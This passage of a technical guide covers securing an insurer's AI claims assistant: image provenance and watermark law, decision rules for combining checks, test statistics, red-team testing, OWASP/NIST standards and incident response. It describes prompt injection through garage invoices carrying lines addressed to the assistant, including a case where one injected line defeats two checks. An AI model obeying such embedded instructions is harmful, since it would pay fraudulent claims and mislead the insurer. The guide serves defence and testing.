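| Moved pixels | Cropping, rotation, scaling | A repairer crops the picture to the door |
| Conversion to paper or screen and back | Printing and scanning, filming a screen | An adjuster scans a printed copy |
| Local edits | Blurred faces | A repairer hides a number plate |

For each case, the tester should record separately whether the manifest is still attached, whether its hard hash matches, and whether the detector can read the watermark. If a platform keeps the manifest but recompresses the picture, the manifest fails validation, which may look worse to a recipient than having no manifest.

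Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If the detector reads the watermark in 46 of 50 pictures sent through an app, the true rate could be from about 81% to 97%. The insurer should also run the detector on unmarked pictures. Even if it raises no false alarms on 300 of them, the false positive rate could be up to 1%.

Some platforms strip manifests during upload. The European Commission's Code encourages online platforms and search engines to preserve metadata marks, but doesn't require them to.

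A company that publishes through social media should therefore run its own tests of how often manifests survive. It can upload signed images, download them again and run a validator on the copies. If all 20 manifests in a test survive, the true rate of loss could still be as high as 14%. The company should test phone apps and websites separately, and repeat the tests regularly because a platform can change its processing at any time.

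### Public checking tools

A C2PA validator can read manifests from any company that follows the standard, but a watermark detector generally works with only one marking technique. Google's SynthID detector, for example, looks for SynthID watermarks. A positive result is useful evidence that a tool using SynthID produced or edited the image. A negative result could mean that the image came from a camera, that its generator used another watermark or none, or that someone removed the SynthID mark.

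Anyone who doesn't know the source of an image may have to try several detectors, and each one adds to the chance of a false alarm. If ten detectors each have a 1% false positive rate and their errors are independent, an ordinary photograph has a 9.6% chance of triggering at least one.

The Code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. They can use a standard interface that passes a query to the right detector, put a publicly readable signpost in the content that shows which detector to use, build a shared detector, or find a comparable solution. The signpost would avoid most unnecessary checks, but someone who wants to hide an image's origin could try to remove it.

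The Code also sets rules for the tools themselves:

- Detection must be free, although a company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users if its costs are substantial. Regulators, the media, researchers and some other groups always have free access.
- The result must indicate, as far as is technically feasible, whether it comes from metadata, a watermark or forensic analysis.
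- Users can download a signed result with a hash of the file they submitted, an identifier for the tool and a time-stamp.
- The company must delete submitted content immediately after the check, apart from minimal data such as traffic logs for security.

The insurer can file the signed result with the claim and show later exactly which file it checked. Before uploading a claimant's photograph to any public tool, the insurer should find out whether the operator has signed the Code, because operators that have not signed may keep the picture.

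The Code's drafters judged that forensic detection, which looks for traces of AI generation without relying on a mark, was not yet mature enough to meet the legal requirements. Signatories may offer it as an extra and restrict the results to experts.

### The EU AI Act

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark outputs in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" where technically possible, given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

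The law firm Paul, Weiss notes exceptions for systems that assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the input. Brightening a photograph probably falls under them. Painting out a bystander is harder to classify, so marking the picture is safer.

The obligation took effect on 2 August 2026. The new Article 111(4) in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers of systems placed on the market before that date until 2 December 2026 to comply. That deadline has passed, so the obligation now covers both old and new systems. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is higher, according to Young and colleagues.

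The Commission published the Code on 10 June 2026 to help companies comply. For images, audio, video and text in formats such as PDF, it requires at least two layers of machine-readable marking, namely signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, because no single technique currently meets all four legal requirements. One layer is enough for free-form text and for certain products that keep their output in a closed environment. Elsewhere, a signatory may use a single technique if it can prove the technique works at least as well, but fingerprinting or logging alone doesn't qualify.

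Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign have to show that their own methods meet Article 50. Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026), an overview by another law firm, reports that the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, have recognised the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. However, according to the Code itself, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and the European Parliament and Council note in the Omnibus that such codes don't create a presumption of conformity.

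The insurer's duties depend on its role. If it only uses another company's image model, it is likely to be a deployer, and the marking duty falls on the provider. Deployers have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes and some AI-generated text published on matters of public interest, but an internal claims report is unlikely to count as such text. If the insurer offers an image tool under its own name, it may be a provider. A British insurer may be covered too. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, reports that the Commission's draft guidelines cover companies outside the EU if the output is used in the Union.

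### The California AI Transparency Act

California's act also covers online platforms and cameras. The table gives the dates that Young and colleagues reported in January 2026. Amendments were still under way then, so anyone who has to comply should check the current official text.

| Start | Who | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Providers of generative AI systems | Offer a visible disclosure, add a hidden one to all AI-generated or altered content, and provide a public detection tool |
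| January 2027 | Large online platforms | Detect provenance data, keep it where technically feasible, and let users inspect it |
| January 2027 | Platforms that host generative AI systems | Not knowingly offer systems that fail to add the required disclosures |
| January 2028 | Makers of cameras and other recording devices | Offer users the option to add provenance data |

The hidden disclosure contains details such as the provider's name, the system's version and the creation date. The act calls the visible kind a "manifest" disclosure, but this is unrelated to a C2PA manifest. The retention duty for platforms goes further than the EU Code and could make C2PA manifests much more useful if platforms comply.

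### The dispute over feasibility

California's legislators want both kinds of disclosure to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. Young and colleagues object that laws have passed that call for technically infeasible measures. Novices can easily remove a visible mark. The team cites 2025 reports that Google's Gemini was good at erasing watermarks and that removal tools for Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, had become common online. Removing a good imperceptible watermark takes more skill, but sophisticated attackers can do it.

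Microsoft would benefit from lighter duties because it offers generative AI products. But much of the evidence on removal comes from outside researchers, and nobody has demonstrated a mark that withstands every attack. Young's team is right if "permanent" means that no skilled attacker can remove the mark.

Both the California act and Article 50 require only what is technically feasible, which narrows the disagreement, but neither specifies how well a mark must perform. The European Commission's Code sets no maximum error rate. Until regulators recognise common benchmarks, signatories test their marks with internal ones, and the authorities can review the results. Two companies could therefore both claim to meet the state of the art even if their marks are removed at very different rates.

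Marks may be worth requiring even if experts can defeat them. Many people who share a generated picture never try to remove its mark, and some who try will lack the skill. The Code also bars signatories from selling or promoting tools designed to circumvent marks. These measures can make careless deception easier to detect, though they won't stop a determined forger.

Young and colleagues are more persuasive about side effects. People who trust visible labels may not check the signed record, so a forged label could discredit a genuine photograph. California's platform rules refer to provenance data that follows "widely adopted specifications", which could include unsigned Exif fields. A platform might therefore display a false capture date beside a signed one. The team recommends that lawmakers distinguish secure from insecure provenance and raise requirements gradually as the technology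 improves.

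## Combining the checks and testing the whole system

By the time the assistant has written its report, the insurer has a dozen or more check results for the claim, from the manifest check on the photograph to the comparison of the total with the invoice. Software has to use them to choose one of four decisions: accept the claim, accept it but limit what the assistant may do, ask for more evidence, or refer the claim to a person.

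### Why an average score is unsafe

Suppose every check gives a score from 0 to 1, and the insurer accepts any claim whose scores average at least 0.7. A garage sends an invoice with a valid signature (1.0), no traces of editing (0.95) and repairs that fit the photograph (0.95). The injection check finds a line addressed to the assistant and gives the invoice 0.1. The average is 0.75, so the claim passes.

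The signature can't offset the injected line. It shows that the line was already there when the garage signed the file, which is more worrying. Averaging the scores also becomes less reliable as checks are added, because a single failure lowers the average less. Nine scores of 0.95 and one of 0 still average 0.86. An attacker can also raise the average by satisfying the easiest checks, for example by writing a description that fits the picture.

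Missing results are also hard to score. Giving a missing manifest a 0 would penalise most honest claimants, and giving it 0.5 would be arbitrary.

Averaging scores is reasonable when several checks test for the same thing. An insurer with two edit detectors can combine their scores if it has tested the combination on pictures whose editing history is known. The combined score still only indicates whether somebody edited the picture.

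### A decision rule

Each check should instead return pass, fail or unknown, and ordinary software should go down a fixed list and use the first row that applies. The list below assumes the insurer lets the assistant pay claims of up to £2,000.

| Results | Decision | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| An injected instruction, or a revoked certificate | Refer to a person | The assistant stops, and nobody uses its draft |
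| A hash mismatch, an edit flag on the damage, or a contradiction that affects the payment | Ask for more evidence | The claimant sends the original or a new photograph, and a person decides if the problem remains |
| No failure, but a fact that decides the payment is unknown | Ask for more evidence, or refer if none can exist | As above |
| No failure, but the photograph's origin is unknown | Accept with limited actions | The assistant may pay up to £300, and an adjuster approves anything above that |
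| Every required check passed | Accept | The usual £2,000 limit applies |

The top row applies to the garage's invoice, whatever its other results. If an unsigned photograph of a £250 scratch has no other problems, the fourth row applies and the assistant pays the claim. Most honest claims will fall under that row until more phones sign their pictures, so the insurer should choose a limit that suits ordinary small repairs.

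A check that crashes or times out counts as unknown, never as a pass. If the converter or the injection check hasn't run, the software should retry it before calling the model. A failed pair hash on a past claim is not the claimant's fault, so the software can drop that record and repeat the run.

New evidence has to go through every check. Otherwise a fraudster could send a harmless photograph first, then an altered one when the insurer asks for more evidence. The insurer should word this request the same way whichever check prompted it, so that it doesn't help anyone work out what to change.

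### What two checks miss together

Suppose the insurer receives 10,000 claims, of which 100 involve tampering. Check A misses 20% of the tampered claims and wrongly flags 2% of the untampered ones. Check B misses 30% and wrongly flags 3%.

If their errors are independent, both checks miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of the tampered claims, or 6. If the errors overlap fully, B misses the same 20 claims as A and another 10 besides, so 20 get past both. The share of sound claims that at least one check flags, with independent errors, is

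1 − (0.98 × 0.97) = 4.94%,

or about 489 of the 9,900. The table divides the claims by which check flagged them.

| Flagged by | Tampered claims | Sound claims | Share tampered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both checks | 56 | 6 | 90% |
| A only | 24 | 192 | 11% |
| B only | 14 | 291 | 4.6% |
| Neither | 6 | 9,411 | 0.06% |

Full overlap would move all 14 tampered claims out of the third row. Every alarm that B raised alone would then be false, so B would add work without catching any additional tampering.

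Real checks usually fall between these extremes, because they often share a weakness, such as relying on the same OCR. The insurer can measure the overlap by running both checks on 200 claims it has altered. Check A should miss about 40 of them. If the errors are independent, B will miss about 12 of those 40. If B misses 25 of them, the combined miss rate is 12.5%, about twice what multiplication predicts. The rate may be even higher against a fraudster who can run both checks and keeps only the forgeries that pass.

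### Reviewer time and the cost of a miss

Say a review takes half an hour and costs £20, and a missed claim costs £1,500 on average. The table compares several policies, assuming for now that reviewers recognise every tampered claim they see.

| Policy | Claims reviewed | Review cost | Cost of misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 | £0 | £150,000 | £150,000 |
| Review every claim | 10,000 | £200,000 | £0 | £200,000 |
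| Review if A flags | 278 | £5,560 | £30,000 | £35,560 |
| Review only if both flag | 62 | £1,240 | £66,000 | £67,240 |
| Review if either flags, independent errors | 583 | £11,660 | £9,000 | £20,660 |
| Review if either flags, fully overlapping misses | 569 | £11,380 | £30,000 | £41,380 |

Reviewing every flagged claim is cheapest if the two detectors' errors are independent. If their misses overlap fully, this policy costs £5,820 more than using detector A alone, so the overlap is worth measuring before the insurer pays for a second detector.

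Reviewers also make mistakes. If they recognise only 80% of the 94 tampered claims that reach them, about 19 get through and cost some £28,000, which is more than the combined cost of all the reviews and the six tampered claims the software misses. Giving reviewers more time or better evidence may therefore save more than improving the detector.

A review is worth its cost when

p × L > c,

where p is the probability that the claim involves tampering, L the loss if it goes unnoticed, and c the cost of the review. With a loss of £1,500, a review pays when p is above 1.3%, which covers every flagged group in the earlier table. With a loss of £300, p has to exceed 6.7%, so a claim that only B flags (4.6%) isn't worth half an hour of a reviewer's time.

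The same reasoning helps set a detector's threshold. Suppose a lower threshold cuts A's misses from 20% to 10% but raises its false positive rate from 2% to 8%. If errors are independent, reviewers see three more tampered claims and 576 more sound ones. The extra reviews cost £11,580, or £3,860 per additional tampered claim. The lower threshold makes sense for large claims, where a miss costs more than £3,860, if tampering is equally common among them.

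These sums leave out the effect on an honest claimant who waits a week for a new door. The insurer should include a realistic amount for delay and complaints in the cost of each false alarm, and limit how long a claim can be on hold.

### The test plan

The insurer needs its own figures for all of this, and it needs test claims whose history it already knows.

| Test items | Examples | Right outcome |
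|---|---|---|
| Sound | Old claims that adjusters investigated and confirmed, including unsigned and blurred photographs | Acceptance, with or without limits |
| Accidentally damaged | A picture that a messaging app resaved, a crooked scan, the wrong photograph from the same phone | A request for evidence, with no suggestion of fraud |
| Deliberately altered | A changed total, an added dent, a false cause, a line addressed to the assistant, a planted past claim | A request for evidence or referral to a person |

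Testers should create each altered claim by editing a sound one, then run both through the system. If the system flags both, it may be reacting to the car or the camera instead of the alteration. For injected lines, a harmless instruction is enough, such as one to include a particular odd word in the report.

Single-step tests measure how often each check misses a problem and how often it raises a false alarm. End-to-end tests send a complete claim through the live software and record what would have been paid. They catch failures that single-step tests can't. For example, an injected line might get past the filter and also make the model mark every statement in the description as supported, so one attack defeats two checks. Or the form for additional photographs might send files straight to the assistant, bypassing an edit detector that works when tested alone.

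The test set should include sources that nobody used to tune the system. If invoices from one garage appear in both the tuning and the test data, a detector can score well by learning that garage's layout. The insurer should reserve all the data from some garages, phone models and editing tools for testing, and include images from at least one generator released after the last tuning.

It should also report results by language, image quality and document type. In the example, the system flags 4.94% of sound claims. That rate could come from flagging 4.4% of 9,400 claims with English invoices and 15% of 500 claims with invoices in other languages. Someone who had an accident abroad would then be more than three times as likely to face a delay, which the overall rate would not show.

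An independent team should then attack the system with full knowledge of its design, because AdaptiveVPI showed that defences that stop fixed attacks can fail against attackers who adjust to them. The team should work on an isolated copy of the system with no real claimants' data, and its pay shouldn't depend on the result. It should report how many attempts it made before the first success and how many succeeded in all. After the insurer fixes a weakness, the team needs to look for a new way through, because repeating the old attack only tests that one fix.

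### What zero failures can prove

Suppose 300 injected invoices go through the system and none changes the payment. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of a clean run would be

0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9%.

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is roughly 3/n at 95% confidence. For example, 300 trials without a failure rule out any rate much above 1%, but not a rate just below it. An insurer that wants to show a rate below 0.1% needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%.

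The trials must be independent. Ten small variations on each of 30 invoices make 300 files, but if the variations all succeed or fail together, the evidence is closer to 30 trials, with a limit of 9.5%. The same limit applies to each language if the insurer divides 300 invoices equally among ten languages, because each then has only 30 invoices.

None of this covers an attacker who adapts, because the calculation assumes that the test invoices and future invoices are random samples from the same population. If one invoice in 200 gets through, a garage that finds it can send the same wording every week, and nearly all of its attempts may succeed. The limit is useful for accidental errors and careless fraud. For determined attackers, the amount of effort the independent team needed is better evidence.

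### What OWASP and NIST ask for

The best-known list of risks for applications built on language models is the Top 10 from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. OWASP (2026) released a new edition in August 2026. The security vendor Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that prompt injection still ranks first and that its entry now covers instructions hidden in images, audio or video.

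A vote among practitioners makes up three-quarters of the ranking, and the remaining quarter comes from 7,714 recorded incidents, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify. Based on incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped off the list. OWASP attributes this to good defences, which keep successful attacks out of the public vulnerability databases that supplied the incidents. It may also be because those databases mainly record software flaws. An insurer that paid a doctored invoice would have little reason to report it there, and might never have noticed that the invoice was altered.

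Misinformation, meaning confident wrong answers, shows the opposite pattern. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom, but it came near the top of the incident record, and OWASP moved it from ninth to seventh. The insurer therefore has as much reason to test for misread totals as for injected lines.

The Top 10 describes risks and possible remedies. OWASP's Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS) sets requirements that an auditor can check, and version 1.0 contains 191 of them in 12 chapters. According to Beard's *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, a commentary from the assurance firm LRQA, the requirements include human approval for high-impact actions, circuit breakers and a way to shut an agent down.

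Each requirement has a level from 1 to 3. OWASP recommends at least Level 2 for most production systems and mentions regulated industries under Level 3, so an insurer has good reason to aim for Level 3. *C11 敵対的堅牢性と攻撃耐性 (Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance)*, a chapter from a draft of the standard, requires operators to stress-test their detectors with attacks designed to evade them, but only at Level 3, so an insurer could have met Level 2 of that draft without such a test.

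Appendix D of the draft (*付録 D*) lists controls, including validation of both images and text and detection of attacks that combine the two. Another control limits each human approval to exact parameters, so that an adjuster who approves £180 to one account hasn't approved £780 to another. The draft may change and has more chapters than the released standard, so a contract should cite requirements from version 1.0 and include the version number.

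The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers more general guidance. Its AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide to governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk, and OWASP describes AISVS as the set of testable controls that such a framework can point to. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) provides NIST's taxonomy of attacks and mitigations, which helps an insurer and its testers use the same names. The OWASP Top 10 has an appendix that maps its risks to nine frameworks, and OWASP's *Resources Library* lists a separate resource that maps 51 vulnerabilities to controls.

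OWASP states that AISVS doesn't cover governance or risk assessment and doesn't recommend tools. The draft requires operators to record how well their detectors work but sets no minimum, so a detector that misses 30% of attacks could satisfy it. An insurer still has to decide for itself what miss rate to accept. The draft's list of input checks also doesn't include checking whether a caption fits its photograph.

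A certificate from an outside laboratory needs similar scrutiny. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology* (2026), a published test plan, includes multimodal prompt injection but follows the 2025 edition of the Top 10. In Japan, AIST's *マルチモーダル AI 品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2026) provides voluntary quality guidelines specifically for multimodal systems.

### The written argument

Test results soon become hard to interpret if nobody writes down what the tests were meant to prove. An assurance argument is a one- or two-page record of a claim specific enough to be proved wrong, the evidence for it, and the assumptions that must stay true for that evidence to support the claim.

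| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | At 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of injected invoices like those in test set 7 change the recommended payment |
| Evidence | No changes in 300 independent end-to-end trials, with a hash of every item and the version of every component |
| Known failures | The independent team succeeded twice in 400 attempts |
| Assumptions | The model reads only the canonical copy, and live invoices resemble the test set |
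| Conditions that void it | A new model, converter or prompt, a confirmed injection in a paid claim, or 12 months without a new test |

No test could establish that "the assistant is secure against prompt injection," and no single failure would clearly refute it, so the claim would be useless. The known failures should appear on the same page as the test results, because a manager who sees only the 300 clean trials will overestimate the protection against someone who studies the system. A named person should be responsible for the argument and have the authority to limit the assistant when one of the conditions applies.

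Software can often check an assumption directly. For example, it can compare the hashes of the copy it logged and the copy it sent to the model, and stop if they differ.

### Logs and live monitoring

OWASP's *2. Input threats* recommends logging the input, preprocessing steps, detection signals, model version, errors, output, and anything a filter blocked. The insurer should link these entries to its conversion and archive logs, and also record which row of the decision rule applied and what the reviewer concluded.

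Such logs contain number plates, addresses and sometimes injuries. OWASP's draft inventory warns against logging prompts without removing personal data, but an investigator may need the exact image. One solution is to keep hashes and results in the general log and the images in a separate store that has stricter access controls and a fixed deletion date.

The alarm rate is easy to monitor. In the example, 5.8% of claims are flagged, so a week with 2,000 claims should bring about 117 alarms, and usually between 96 and 137. A week with 60 alarms deserves as much attention as a week with 180, because the low count may mean that a detector has stopped running.

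Alarms don't show how many altered claims the checks miss, and spot checks of unflagged claims seldom find any. The insurer can learn more by adding test claims with known alterations to the live stream, with payment disabled. If it adds 25 a month and the checks normally catch 94%, they would miss seven or more by chance in fewer than one month in a thousand.

### When an attack gets through

Suppose an adjuster notices that one garage's invoices have contained a line addressed to the assistant since March. The insurer needs to know in advance who acts and in what order. OWASP's (2025) guide to AI incident response covers severity ratings, the extent of the damage, response times, containment, recovery and the review afterwards.

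To contain the attack, the team sends this garage's invoices to a person and removes the assistant's power to pay them. The team then preserves the original files and searches the text of all canonical copies for the same line, because other garages may have used it. It also checks whether any affected claim entered the archive. The filter should be changed only after these steps, since changing it earlier can make it harder to establish which claims the attack influenced.

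Severity should depend on the money paid and the number of claims affected, not on how ingenious the attack was. The insurer should correct payments and tell honest claimants if it mishandled their claims. It should then add the attack and several variations of it to the test set.

The plan also has to work without the assistant. OWASP's draft inventory lists two common mistakes: not testing a rollback until it is needed, and shutting down a model but leaving its tools connected. A yearly exercise can expose both mistakes, and it shows whether the adjusters can keep up with claims by hand.

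### When to test again

A change to any component can invalidate earlier results, even if the change looks like an improvement.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model, or an update by the company that hosts it | All end-to-end tests, and the independent attack |
| New resizing library, image size or token budget | Comparison of copies, small print, text that appears after shrinking, damage detection |
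| New prompt or new tool for the assistant | Injection, false descriptions, limits on actions |
| New upload form or phone app | Manifest survival, hash mismatches, false alarms from recompression |
| Revised C2PA specification or trust list | Manifest validation, including revoked certificates |
| New image generator or editing tool | Edit detection, on fresh samples |
| New search model for the archive | Planted records, aimed at one query and at many |

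The insurer can schedule most of these tests itself, but a supplier may change a hosted model without notice. The insurer should ask for a fixed version and for warning of updates. It can also run 50 stored claims every night. The converter's output should match the stored hashes exactly, so any difference shows that the resizing has changed. The model's answers will vary slightly from night to night, so the insurer needs a few weeks of normal results before it can tell ordinary variation from a new model.
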